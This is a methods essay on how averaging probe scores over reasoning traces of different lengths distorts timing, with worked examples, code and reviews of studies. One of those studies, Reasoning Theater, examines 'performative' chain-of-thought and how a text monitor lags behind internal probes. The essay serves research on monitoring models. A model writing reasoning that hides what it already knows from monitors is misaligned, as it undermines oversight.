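This smearing could badly mislead someone designing a monitor. Suppose the score sits at 0.1 and briefly reaches 0.9 in every response. If the timing of the peak scatters by 10 points, the average never rises above 0.26. A researcher who plans to raise an alarm at 0.5 would conclude from the plot that the alarm would never go off, when it would go off in every response. Groups with identical peaks can also appear to differ, because the group with more regular timing gets a taller average peak.

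### Events that keep their length in tokens

The events so far have had a fixed width on the percent axis. An event with a fixed length in tokens, like the 60-token restatement described earlier, gets narrower on that axis as responses get longer. If it is also start-locked (at a fixed token distance from the start), it moves left.

If a score is 1 from token 51 to token 70 and 0 everywhere else, averaging it over equal numbers of 200-token and 2,000-token responses gives two peaks, each 0.5 high. The long responses produce one at about 2.5 to 3.5% of completion, and the short responses produce the other at about 25 to 35%. A reader would probably describe an early phase and a later one, although no response contains more than one event. With 20 bins, the early peak would also drop to 0.1, because the 20-token event would be averaged over a 100-token bin in each long response.

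When lengths vary continuously, the two peaks merge into a smear. The result is easiest to see with a jump. If the score goes from 0 to 1 at token 60 in every response, a response of *T* tokens has jumped by position *u* when 60/*T* ≤ *u*, so

average at *u* = share of responses with at least 60/*u* tokens

The shape of this curve reflects only the distribution of lengths. If lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 200 to 2,000 tokens, the average is 0.22 at 5%, 0.52 at 10%, 0.82 at 20% and 1 at 30%. The curve looks like a property that emerges over the first third of the reasoning, even though the model always reaches it at the same token.

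Averaging also smears events that occur a fixed number of tokens before the end. A jump 60 tokens before the end comes 70% of the way through the short responses and 97% of the way through the long ones. The average at *u* is the share of responses with at most 60/(1 − *u*) tokens.

### The same problem in statistics and medicine

Statisticians have long known about this effect. *Review of Functional Data Analysis* (Wang, Chiou and Müller, 2015) calls the ordinary average "inefficient and uninterpretable" when curves peak at different times, because the mean curve then resembles none of the individual curves. This is fair for peaks, but "uninterpretable" is too strong for a score that jumps once between two known levels, because the average then gives the exact distribution of jump positions. It does not show the course of a typical response.

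The distortion remains even if responses run ahead of the shared timetable as often as they run behind, a balance that Panaretos and Zemel (2016) assume in *Amplitude and Phase Variation of Point Processes*. They also describe a problem for principal component analysis, a method that summarizes many curves by a few typical patterns of variation. If the analyst ignores differences in timing, the patterns become more diffuse and it takes more of them to describe the data. Applied to resampled probe scores, this analysis could therefore find several components even if the responses differ only in where a single jump occurs.

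A recent medical study quantifies the gap between the average and the individual. In *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026) analysed 361 measurements of HIV in the blood of 46 patients who had started treatment. The amount of HIV falls steeply at first and then levels off. When the researchers fitted two straight lines to each patient's data separately, the median turning point came after 0.60 months, but individual turning points ranged from 0.25 to 2.45 months. The median slope was −3.99 per month before the turn and −0.01 after it, on a scale where each unit is a factor of ten.

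If every patient turned abruptly, the average slope would still change smoothly. When half of the patients had turned, it would be around −2, a rate at which no typical patient declines. Burger and colleagues also compared the average curve with that of a hypothetical patient with a typical turning point and sharpness of turn. With values based on their fitted model, the curves differed by up to 0.41 units, or a factor of 2.6 in the amount of virus.

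The patients probably did not turn abruptly, though. Burger and colleagues fitted one model with abrupt turns and one with gradual turns, and the gradual model predicted held-out measurements better (by 21.1 in log predictive density, with a standard error of 7.0). The average could not have settled this, because both models produce a smooth average. The evidence came from individual patients, and it was limited because the median patient had only eight measurements. Burger and colleagues warn that sparse data can make it hard to tell the timing of a transition from its width.

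Neuroscientists have argued over the same ambiguity in brain recordings, where average activity often ramps up before a decision or a movement. Activity could ramp up in single trials too, or each trial could contain one step at a different time. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* describes an attempt to sort single trials into these two types with a statistical model. About half the trials fitted a ramp better, and about half fitted a step better. The researchers favour ramps based on other evidence, but the result shows that looking at single trajectories doesn't always resolve the question when the measurements are noisy.

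### How *Reasoning Theater* measures when an answer becomes readable

The study by Boppana and colleagues is a good test of these ideas because its main result is a set of average curves on the percent axis, and it also includes analysis of single responses. Boppana and colleagues tested whether two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), already have an answer while they are still writing out their reasoning. The researchers call reasoning written after the model has its answer performative.

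They compare three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace:

- **Attention probes.** These give each token so far a learned weight, combine the activations accordingly and choose one of the four options. Boppana and colleagues trained them on traces cut at random points, so that they would work at any length.
- **Forced answering.** They cut the trace, end the reasoning and have the model choose an option at once.
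- **A monitor.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the text so far. It names the option that the reasoning seems to be heading for, or gives no prediction if the text doesn't yet favour one.

The probes were accurate from the beginning on MMLU-Redux and improved gradually on GPQA-Diamond. Forced answering followed the same pattern. The monitor lagged behind at first on MMLU but rose with the other two on GPQA. Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on MMLU and more often genuine on GPQA.

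The averages do support a claim about how early answers are readable overall. Across all positions, the best DeepSeek-R1 probe was right 88.0% of the time on 528 held-out MMLU questions and 67.8% of the time on 157 GPQA questions. A control probe trained on random labels got 28.2% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the probe's prediction for every response switched once from guessing to a lasting correct answer, these accuracies would put the average switch 16% of the way through the response on MMLU and 43% on GPQA. The GPQA figure may be too late, because Boppana and colleagues used the probes trained on MMLU there, and imperfect transfer also lowers accuracy. But forced answering, which needs no probe, shows the same difference between the two sets of questions.

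The accuracy curves cannot show whether the answer becomes readable gradually within a response. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the curve for a single response can only jump, and an average over responses looks gradual only when those jumps occur at different positions. The probe's confidence in the correct option might grow slowly in each response or jump from 30% to 90% in one step, but the accuracy curve would be the same in both cases if that option overtook the others at the same positions.

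Boppana and colleagues come close to the stronger claim when they write that answers become decodable much more gradually "for GPQA-D responses" and take this to imply more genuine computation. They are right that the change is gradual across the whole set of responses. But this doesn't show that the answer emerges gradually within a single response, because the average would look the same if the model found each answer suddenly, at a different point in each response.

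### What the performativity rate measures

To turn the curves into a single number, Boppana and colleagues fit a quadratic to each method's average accuracy, take the slopes in bins of 5%, and average the difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's. They call the size of this difference the performativity rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
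| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They interpret a rate near 0 as a sign of genuine reasoning, in which each stretch of text raises the probe's accuracy and the monitor's by about the same amount. The difference between the two sets of questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS.

The rate contains less information about the course of reasoning than it seems to, because a curve's average slope over the whole axis equals its total rise from start to finish. If the probe's accuracy went from 0.80 to 1.00 and the monitor's from 0.35 to 1.00, the rises would be 0.20 and 0.65, and the rate would be their difference, 0.45, whatever path the curves took in between. This remains true if one takes the absolute difference in each bin before averaging, as long as the same curve is steeper throughout. The rate therefore mostly measures how far ahead the probe is at the start,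 provided the two methods finish at similar levels.

The quadratic fit also removes any sharp change in the average. If the accuracy in every response jumped from 0 to 1 at exactly the 50% mark, the average would jump there too, but the best-fitting quadratic would be a straight line with the same slope in every bin. Boppana and colleagues sensibly use the fit because the number of responses varies between bins, especially for GPT-OSS, which has shorter traces. But its slopes can't be used to tell sudden change from gradual change, even in the average.

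A rate near 0 also doesn't show that the probe and the monitor move together within each response. The probe might detect the answer at 30% and the monitor at 70% in one response, with the order reversed in another. The two average curves would then coincide, although the methods were 40 points apart in both responses. The monitor could come first on GPQA, where the transferred probe may miss an answer that the text already reveals. To show that the two methods move together, we would have to measure the gap in each response before averaging.

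### What single responses add

The two individual traces printed in the paper, for the history question and the Python question, both come from MMLU. The first is flat and the second reverses suddenly, so neither shows slow, steady growth. Two examples chosen as illustrations can't establish what is typical, but the paper also reports that in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU (about 41%), the probe began with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that level. The answer was readable throughout those traces, which the average accuracy curve can't show.

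Those confident traces also contained fewer points where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest). The abstract describes such points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a twofold difference is too small to justify that wording.

Boppana and colleagues tested whether these turning points in the text coincide with changes inside the model. They counted a probe shift whenever the probability of the leading option changed by 20 points between two consecutive steps, and looked for turning points within the next ten steps. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA. The results for GPT-OSS were different again, and changing the window or the threshold changed the results substantially.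 They conclude that the timing of internal changes relative to the text varies across responses, datasets and models.

That conclusion is a reason to distrust the average as a picture of any single response, because variable timing causes smearing, but it doesn't show how common sudden changes are on GPQA. The test would also miss gradual growth. A confidence that rose from 25% to 95% by 5 points per step would take 14 steps and never count as a shift.

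Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) give better evidence on this point in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. Using three models and four sets of problems, including GPQA-Diamond, they cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer each time and recorded the model's confidence in it. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the GPT-OSS model above, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. On a set of maths problems, the model's confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final level. This pattern arises when confidence jumps within a response rather than rising gradually.

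The positions of these jumps varied widely. Depending on the problem set, the largest rise often came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in a Gemma model and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Averaging gpt-oss-20b's traces over all four sets would therefore smear the rise even if it came at the same percentage in every trace within a set.

Scalena and colleagues, however, left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removes flat traces and favours those more likely to contain a jump. They also measured forced answers instead of applying a probe to the activations, and the 4.6-fold ratio is for one model. Their results make it likely that scattered jumps contribute to the gradual GPQA average, in line with the sudden rises that Bachmann and colleagues found in single traces. The results don't show that jumps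 account for all of it, especially not in DeepSeek-R1, which Scalena and colleagues did not test.

A jump may also be temporary. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, counts a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later point. By this definition, the model mostly committed near the end of the trace, although it could often give the right answer straight after the prompt. Because a correct answer can later be lost, the average accuracy at *u* may be much higher than the share of responses that have committed. Even a flat curve is ambiguous, since an accuracy of 70% at every position could mean that 70% of the responses are right throughout, or that every response keeps switching and is right 70% of the time.

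Other researchers can check this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS by counting how many of the rises happen in one step and how many last. Boppana and colleagues have published the predictions of all three methods for each test response, including those on GPQA-Diamond.

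## Checking the fit and choosing another alignment

An average curve on the percent axis can't show whether that axis suits the data, so the analyst has to check the individual responses. Plotting them takes the least work, and a prediction test takes the most. The test case here is eight invented responses in which a probe score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there.

| Length in tokens | Jump at token | Relative position | Tokens left after the jump |
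|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 120 |
| 200 | 110 | 55% | 90 |
| 400 | 90 | 23% | 310 |
| 400 | 125 | 31% | 275 |
| 800 | 85 | 11% | 715 |
| 800 | 130 | 16% | 670 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 6% | 1,500 |
| 1,600 | 140 | 9% | 1,460 |

On the percent axis, the average activation climbs in small steps from 0.2 just before the 6% mark to 0.8 at 55%. It looks as if the activation builds up over the first half of the reasoning.

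### Plots that take a few minutes

One check uses two heat maps, each with one response per row, colour for the score, and rows sorted by length. The horizontal axis is tokens from the start on one map and percent of completion on the other. Events at a fixed share of the length form a vertical edge on the percentage map, and events a fixed number of tokens from the start form one on the token map. In the example, the edge on the token map stays between tokens 80 and 140, while the edge on the percentage map slants from about 50% in the shortest responses to 6 to 9% in the longest. Heat maps also show patterns that the later checks can miss, such as scores that rise and fall back, or responses in which nothing happens.

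Sorting the rows by the position of the event can mislead, because rows of pure noise sorted by their highest point also form a neat diagonal. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* avoided this problem by using 50 trials to set the order of the brain cells and plotting their activity from the other 235. Each response happens only once, so it can't be split this way. Sorting by length is safer because length doesn't depend on the scores.

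The next check is to split the responses into short and long ones and overlay their average curves. If timing is proportional to length, the curves coincide. In the example, the short half reaches 0.5 at 31% and the long half at 9%, but they reach it at 90 and 100 tokens. With real data, a gap on the percent axis may also come from differences in problem difficulty, so it helps to compare short and long responses to the same problem.

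The final check is to redraw the overall average aligned from the start and from the end, using only the stretch where every response has data, which is 200 tokens for the eight responses. The start-aligned average rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between tokens 80 and 140. The end-aligned average rises only from 0.65 to 0.8, because six of the eight jumps happen before the last 200 tokens. On the percent axis, the rise takes 49 percentage points, or about 290 tokens in a response of median length (600 tokens), compared with 60 tokens on the start-aligned curve.

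### Event position against length

The plots give an impression, and a regression puts a number on it. Find the event in each response, plot the logarithm of its token number *k* against the logarithm of the length *T*, and fit a straight line. If the event always comes at the same share *c* of the response, then *k* = *cT* and

log *k* = log *c* + log *T*

so the slope is 1. If the event always comes at the same token, the slope is 0. The example gives 0.10, with a standard error of 0.09.

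The percent axis requires both a slope of 1 and relative positions *k*/*T* that lie close together, because events scattered at random through each response also give a slope of 1. For such events, *k* = *UT*, where *U* is a random share unrelated to length, so log *U* only adds noise around the line. If events are equally likely anywhere in the response, the standard deviation of *k*/*T* is 29 percentage points. A standard deviation of 5 points would spread a sudden jump over about 13 points of the average curve, by the earlier calculation for smeared steps.

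End-locked events can also be mistaken for events at a fixed percentage of completion. A jump 60 tokens before the end comes at token 140 of a 200-token response and at token 1,940 of a 2,000-token one, which gives a slope of 1.14. With noisy data, that slope can't be distinguished from 1. Repeating the regression with the number of tokens left after the event solves this problem.

| Timing of the event | Slope for tokens from the start | Slope for tokens from the end | Standard deviation of relative positions |
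|---|---|---|---|
| Start-locked | 0 | above 1 | depends on the lengths |
| End-locked | above 1 | 0 | depends on the lengths |
| Proportional | 1 | 1 | small |
| Random | 1 | 1 | about 29 points |
| The eight responses | 0.10 | 1.27 | 16 points |

Estimating the slope takes a fair amount of data when timing is irregular. With random events and the eight lengths above, the standard error of the slope would be 0.46, so the estimate could easily come out near 0 or near 2. With 200 responses spread over the same lengths, the standard error would be 0.09.

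The definition of the event can also produce a pattern when the score is pure noise. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold. In responses much longer than 100 tokens, the first crossing then comes at about token 100 on average, whatever the length, so it looks start-locked. The last crossing looks end-locked for the same reason, and the highest score can fall anywhere, which gives a slope of 1. It is safer to count a crossing only if the score stays above the threshold for, say, 20 tokens, and to run the same search on a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The analyst should also state how many responses contain no event.

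### A planted step

The next check tests the whole analysis on an event whose timing is known. The test data combine the real response lengths with realistic noise, which the control probe's scores can supply, and add a step at a chosen token in every response. These data then go through the same smoothing, binning and averaging as before.

An artificial step inserted at token 100 of each of the eight responses falls at 50, 25, 12.5 and 6% of the four lengths. The average then rises between 6 and 50%, almost exactly as in the original curve, so the differences in length are enough to explain the slow rise in the example. A step inserted at 20% of each response instead makes the average rise within a single 5% bin, quite unlike the original curve.

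Planted steps also expose mistakes in the code. If a step planted at 20% appears at 25%, or is spread over 15 percentage points, the bin edges are wrong or the smoothing window is too wide. A one-token spike is also worth planting, to see how much of its height remains after binning and smoothing.

### Predicting held-out responses

A planted step shows that one kind of timing could have produced the curve, but other kinds might have too. To choose between alignments, we can leave out each response in turn and predict where its event falls from the events in the others. With start alignment, the prediction is the median token position of those events. With the percent axis, it is their median position as a share of response length, and with end alignment, it is their median distance from the end.

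For the 1,600-token response that jumps at token 100, the other seven have a median position of 22.5%, so the percent axis predicts token 360. Start alignment predicts token 110. Over all eight responses, the mean errors are:

| Alignment | Mean error in tokens | Mean error as a share of length |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 24 | 5% |
| Percent axis | 104 | 16% |
| From the end | 438 | 49% |

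Errors in tokens give long responses more weight, so both columns are useful, and here they agree. If the responses had similar lengths, the three alignments would predict about equally well and the percent axis would do no harm. If all three predict badly, the timing is irregular, and a histogram of event positions is more informative than any average curve.

The following function runs the regressions and the prediction test.

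```python
import numpy as np

def timing_checks(k, T):             # event token and length per response
    k, T = np.asarray(k, float), np.asarray(T, float)
    slope = lambda y: np.polyfit(np.log(T), np.log(y), 1)[0]
    errors = {"start": [], "percent": [], "end": []}
    for i in range(len(k)):
        o = np.arange(len(k)) != i   # all responses except number i
        guess = {"start": np.median(k[o]),
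                 "percent": T[i] * np.median((k / T)[o]),
                 "end": T[i] - np.median((T - k)[o])}
        for name, g in guess.items():
            errors[name].append(abs(np.clip(g, 1, T[i]) - k[i]))
    return (slope(k), slope(T - k + 1), np.std(k / T),
            {name: np.mean(e) for name, e in errors.items()})
```

When there are several responses per problem, the test should hold out all of a problem's responses together, because the others would otherwise leak information about the one being predicted. When the score has no clear event, each alignment can be tested by averaging the remaining responses under it, mapping the average curve back onto the held-out response and comparing the two token by token. The comparison should use only tokens that every alignment can predict, since a curve aligned from the start has no values beyond the end of the longest remaining response.

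### Controls for position and content

A curve can pass all of these checks and still have little to do with the content of the reasoning. Later text is longer and more conclusive in style, and either property could change a score. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) designed three controls for these effects. They tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, cutting each reasoning trace after every tenth of its tokens and forcing an answer at each cut. The full traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points over no reasoning.

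They then replaced each partial trace with other text of the same length:

| Text in place of the real partial trace | What it keeps | Change in accuracy against no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | length | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| Reasoning about another question | length and form | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The same tokens in random order | length and vocabulary | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

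Most of the gain therefore depends on coherent reasoning about the question. The gain that remains after shuffling probably comes from individual words, such as the name of an option.

The swapped text has the same number of tokens as the text it replaces, but it may cover a different fraction of its trace. If the original trace has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000, the first eighth of the other trace replaces the first half of the original. Controlling for the stage of the reasoning would require swapping text between traces of similar length.

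Ballon and colleagues also found an artefact at the end of the axis, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped between 90 and 100% of the trace. They traced the drop to a formatting command for boxed answers, which appeared in 27% of the model's traces and biased it towards option A. An analyst who saw only the average might have concluded that the last tenth of the reasoning made the answers worse.

The same controls work for probes. One is to run the model on the question followed by another question's reasoning, then apply the probe to the recorded activations. If the curve hardly changes, the probe responds to position or style. Shuffled text is a weaker test here because a probe trained on normal text may behave unpredictably on it.

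The natural control for a probe meant to locate an event is a guess based on length alone. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the point of no return in incorrect maths traces from two Qwen3 models. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and had the model continue several times from about every second step. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the success rate never again exceeds 10%. The median failing step came 70% of the way through the trace for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion one.

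Their length rule turns the percent axis into a predictor. For a trace with *L* steps, numbered from 0, it predicts step

round(*f*(*L* − 1))

where *f* is a single share fitted on other problems. With *f* = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step trace without looking at the trace at all. On 2,289 held-out traces from the smaller model, it came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. A neural network that read the activations of the complete trace managed 46.3% on average, and in ten training runs it never beat the rule. On the larger model, a different probe scored 42.9% against the rule's 50.3%.

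The network learned something besides length, since an average of five networks beat the rule by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), though only under one of two training settings. The failure may also have technical causes. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that their labels, which rest on 4 to 16 continuations per step, are too noisy. An offset in their recordings also meant that, for about half the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The rule's success doesn't prove that the timing is proportional, because a margin of two steps either way covers half of a ten-step trace, and a rule that counts back from the end might do equally well.

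In the same study, a separate probe for correctness gave lower scores at the failing step than at other steps, by 0.021 for the smaller model and 0.035 for the larger. When failing steps were compared only with steps within 15 percentage points of the same relative position, the drop shrank to 0.002 and 0.005, and only the larger model's drop could still be distinguished from zero. About 90% of the original drop in the smaller model and 86% in the larger therefore arose because failing steps occur late. Matching positions in this way takes almost no extra work, and anyone who reports that a score changes at some event should do it.

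### Aligning from one end

If the checks indicate that responses align better at the start or the end, the simplest remedy is to count tokens from that point. This needs no fitting, and a slope still measures change per token. Short responses drop out, as described at the beginning, so the curve should stop where the shortest response runs out, or the plot should show how many responses remain.

An analyst interested in both the start and end of responses can plot the first 200 tokens and the last 200 tokens in separate panels. If a response has fewer than 400 tokens, some of them will appear in both panels, which is harmless as long as nobody treats the panels as independent evidence.

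### Landmark registration

Many events do not occur at a fixed distance from either the start or the end of a response. If the analyst can identify such events, landmark registration aligns them across responses and stretches only the text between them.

In the study of action symbols, the researchers aligned trials using events that occur in every trial, such as the appearance of an image, the go signal and the reward. They found the median duration of each segment between neighbouring events and joined these medians into a typical trial. Then they stretched every trial linearly, segment by segment, to match it. This changed the timing of the firing rates but not their values.

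For a response, the landmarks could be the first token, the end of the restated question, the first statement of the answer and the last token. If a segment runs from token *a* to token *b* in the response and from *A* to *B* in the typical response, token *k* moves to

*A* + (*B* − *A*)(*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

In the earlier example, two responses reach the answer at token 400 and end at tokens 500 and 2,000. The segments after the answer have 100 and 1,600 tokens, with a median of 850, so the typical response gives its answer at token 400 and ends at token 1,250. Token 450 of the short response and token 1,200 of the long one are both halfway through the checking, so both move to token 825.

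The percent axis is landmark registration with only two landmarks, the first and last tokens. Each extra landmark corrects the timing at one point, but the method still assumes a uniform pace between landmarks. Responses that lack a landmark have to go into a separate group, and if landmarks appear in a different order in some responses, no single stretched axis can align them all. Labelling errors also blur the average, by about 30 tokens if the labelling model misplaces the first statement of the answer by 30 tokens in either direction.

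Landmarks should come from the text, not from the score the analyst wants to average. Aligning responses at the moment the score crosses 0.5 produces a sharp rise in the average at that point, regardless of what the model was doing.

### Fitting the warp to the data

If there are no usable landmarks, you can estimate each response's warp from its activations or scores by searching for a common template and the stretching that makes each response resemble it. The simplest warp shifts the template earlier or later, which takes one number per response. A linear warp can also stretch the template, which takes two. A piecewise-linear warp has bends, and each bend adds two more numbers for its positions in the response and the template.

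Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings through Robust and Interpretable Time Warping*, applied this approach to recordings of many brain cells at once. They found precise firing patterns from the recordings alone, and piecewise-linear warps were often enough. The method is workable because timing varied together across cells in the same trial, so many noisy signals can share one warp. A researcher comparing responses could likewise fit one warp per response to many probes or layers together. It makes sense to start with shifts and add flexibility only if it improves predictions on signals left out of the fitting.

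Dynamic time warping, or DTW, allows far more freedom. It compares two series and may match any token of one with any token of the other, as long as the order stays the same and no token goes unmatched. Let *c*(*u*, *v*) be the difference between the score at token *u* of one response and the score at token *v* of the other. The lowest total cost of matching everything up to that pair is

*D*(*u*, *v*) = min of
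- *D*(*u* − 1, *v*) + *c*(*u*, *v*)
- *D*(*u*, *v* − 1) + *c*(*u*, *v*)
- *D*(*u* − 1, *v* − 1) + 2*c*(*u*, *v*)

The last option moves forward in both responses at once and counts the difference twice, so that a diagonal step has no built-in advantage over two single steps. In the first row and column, the costs simply add up. For scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 in one response (down the side) and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 in the other (across the top), the totals are:

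| | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.8** | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The final distance, in the bottom right cell, is 0. Tracing the path with the smallest total distance back from that cell recovers the alignment. This path matches the first token of the short response with the first three tokens of the long one, and the jumps line up exactly.

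The DTW table has one cell for every pair of tokens, so two 2,000-token responses need 4 million cells. Aligning every pair among 500 such responses would take about 500 billion cells, so it makes sense to bin the scores first. DTW also aligns only two series at a time, so the analyst has to choose or construct a template to average many responses.

Krotov, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2025), in *Time-warping analysis for biological signals*, describe another weakness of DTW called pinching, in which it stretches or compresses part of a signal too much. They recommend elastic alignment, which compares slopes instead of raw values and penalizes such distortion. In a test on 500 artificial curves, elastic alignment recovered peak heights and timing much more accurately than uniform rescaling, so they plotted its height errors on a scale 100 times finer and its timing errors on a scale 10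 times finer. But the curves differed only in the height, width and timing of their peaks, so they were all smooth. Jagged probe scores would need smoothing first, because elastic alignment would react to every jump in slope.

### False features and how to avoid them

A flexible warp can create a common feature out of noise. Suppose the scores in 500 responses of 100 tokens each are independent noise, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If we shift each response so that its highest score falls at the same place, the average shows a spike of 0.55 on a flat line at about 0.3. No response contains an event, yet adding more responses only makes the spike look cleaner. DTW can do the same with many accidental bumps at once. It would match 0, 1, 0, 0 perfectly with 0, 0, 1, 0, whether the two spikes reflect the same event or are only noise.

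The remedy is to fit the warps on one signal and average another. In the noise example, the average of a second probe with independent noise would stay flat at 0.3 after the same shifts. If both probes respond to a real event, the shifts will sharpen the second average too. The signals need separate sources of noise, which two probes on the same layer may not have. Confidence from forced answers is a better signal to pair with a probe, because it comes from a separate run of the model. A further control is to exchange the warps among responses of similar length. If the second average is just as sharp with the exchanged warps, fitting a separate warp to each response has not improved the alignment.

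Williams and colleagues give the risk of overfitting as a reason to prefer linear and piecewise-linear warps to DTW. An analyst who uses DTW can reduce this risk by limiting the warp, for example by forbidding matches between tokens more than 10 percentage points apart.

A study of robots shows why a better alignment doesn't necessarily give a better answer. In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot model works better when scenes and instructions that it represents as similar also call for similar movements. They found each recorded movement's closest neighbours, either with DTW or by comparing movements moment by moment, and measured how well these matched the closest neighbours in the model's representations. DTW raised the average agreement across 12 models by 34% for the longest movements (220 time steps, or about 15 seconds), but by only 1% for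 movements of 7 steps.

This gain is probably not just an artefact, because agreement with the models' representations improved even though DTW never used them. But the gain was similar for every model, so it hardly changed their ranking. The correlation between agreement and success at robot tasks was 0.617 without DTW and 0.610 with it. The simple comparison would have been enough to answer Xie and colleagues' question. However, the movements in their study all had the same number of steps, so the result doesn't show what DTW would do for responses of very different lengths.

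The evidence for text is similar. In *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garcés Arias (2026) used dynamic time warping (DTW) to compare how repetition develops in 250 machine-written texts and in human ones. Closeness to the human curves had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings of quality, compared with 0.53 for a score based on simple averages over each text. Garcés Arias concludes that the comparison does not establish an advantage for temporal alignment.

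### Matching the alignment to the question

Percentages are the natural unit for measuring how many tokens early stopping would save, since the saving is a share of the response's length. In the eight responses, stopping at the jump would save an average of 76% of each response but 86% of all tokens, which is the figure that matters for the computing bill.

No average curve reliably shows the order of two events, so the order has to be read within each response. Suppose event A comes 20%, 40% and 60% of the way through three responses, and event B comes at 30%, 50% and 10%. A comes first in two of the three, yet the average curve for B is ahead of the curve for A, because B's positions in ascending order are 10%, 30% and 50%.

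| Question | Alignment | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a coarse trend over the response? | Percent axis with 10 to 20 bins | Separate curves for short and long responses |
| What share of tokens could early stopping save? | Percent position of the event in each response | The mean saving per response and the saving over all tokens |
| When does a property first appear? | Event token in each response, then a curve aligned from whichever end or landmark predicts best | The spread of event positions and the share of responses without the event |
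| Which of two events comes first? | Token difference within each response, with landmark registration for plots | The share of responses with each order |
| When should a live monitor raise an alarm? | Tokens from the start, or time since a landmark that has already occurred | False alarms per response, by length |
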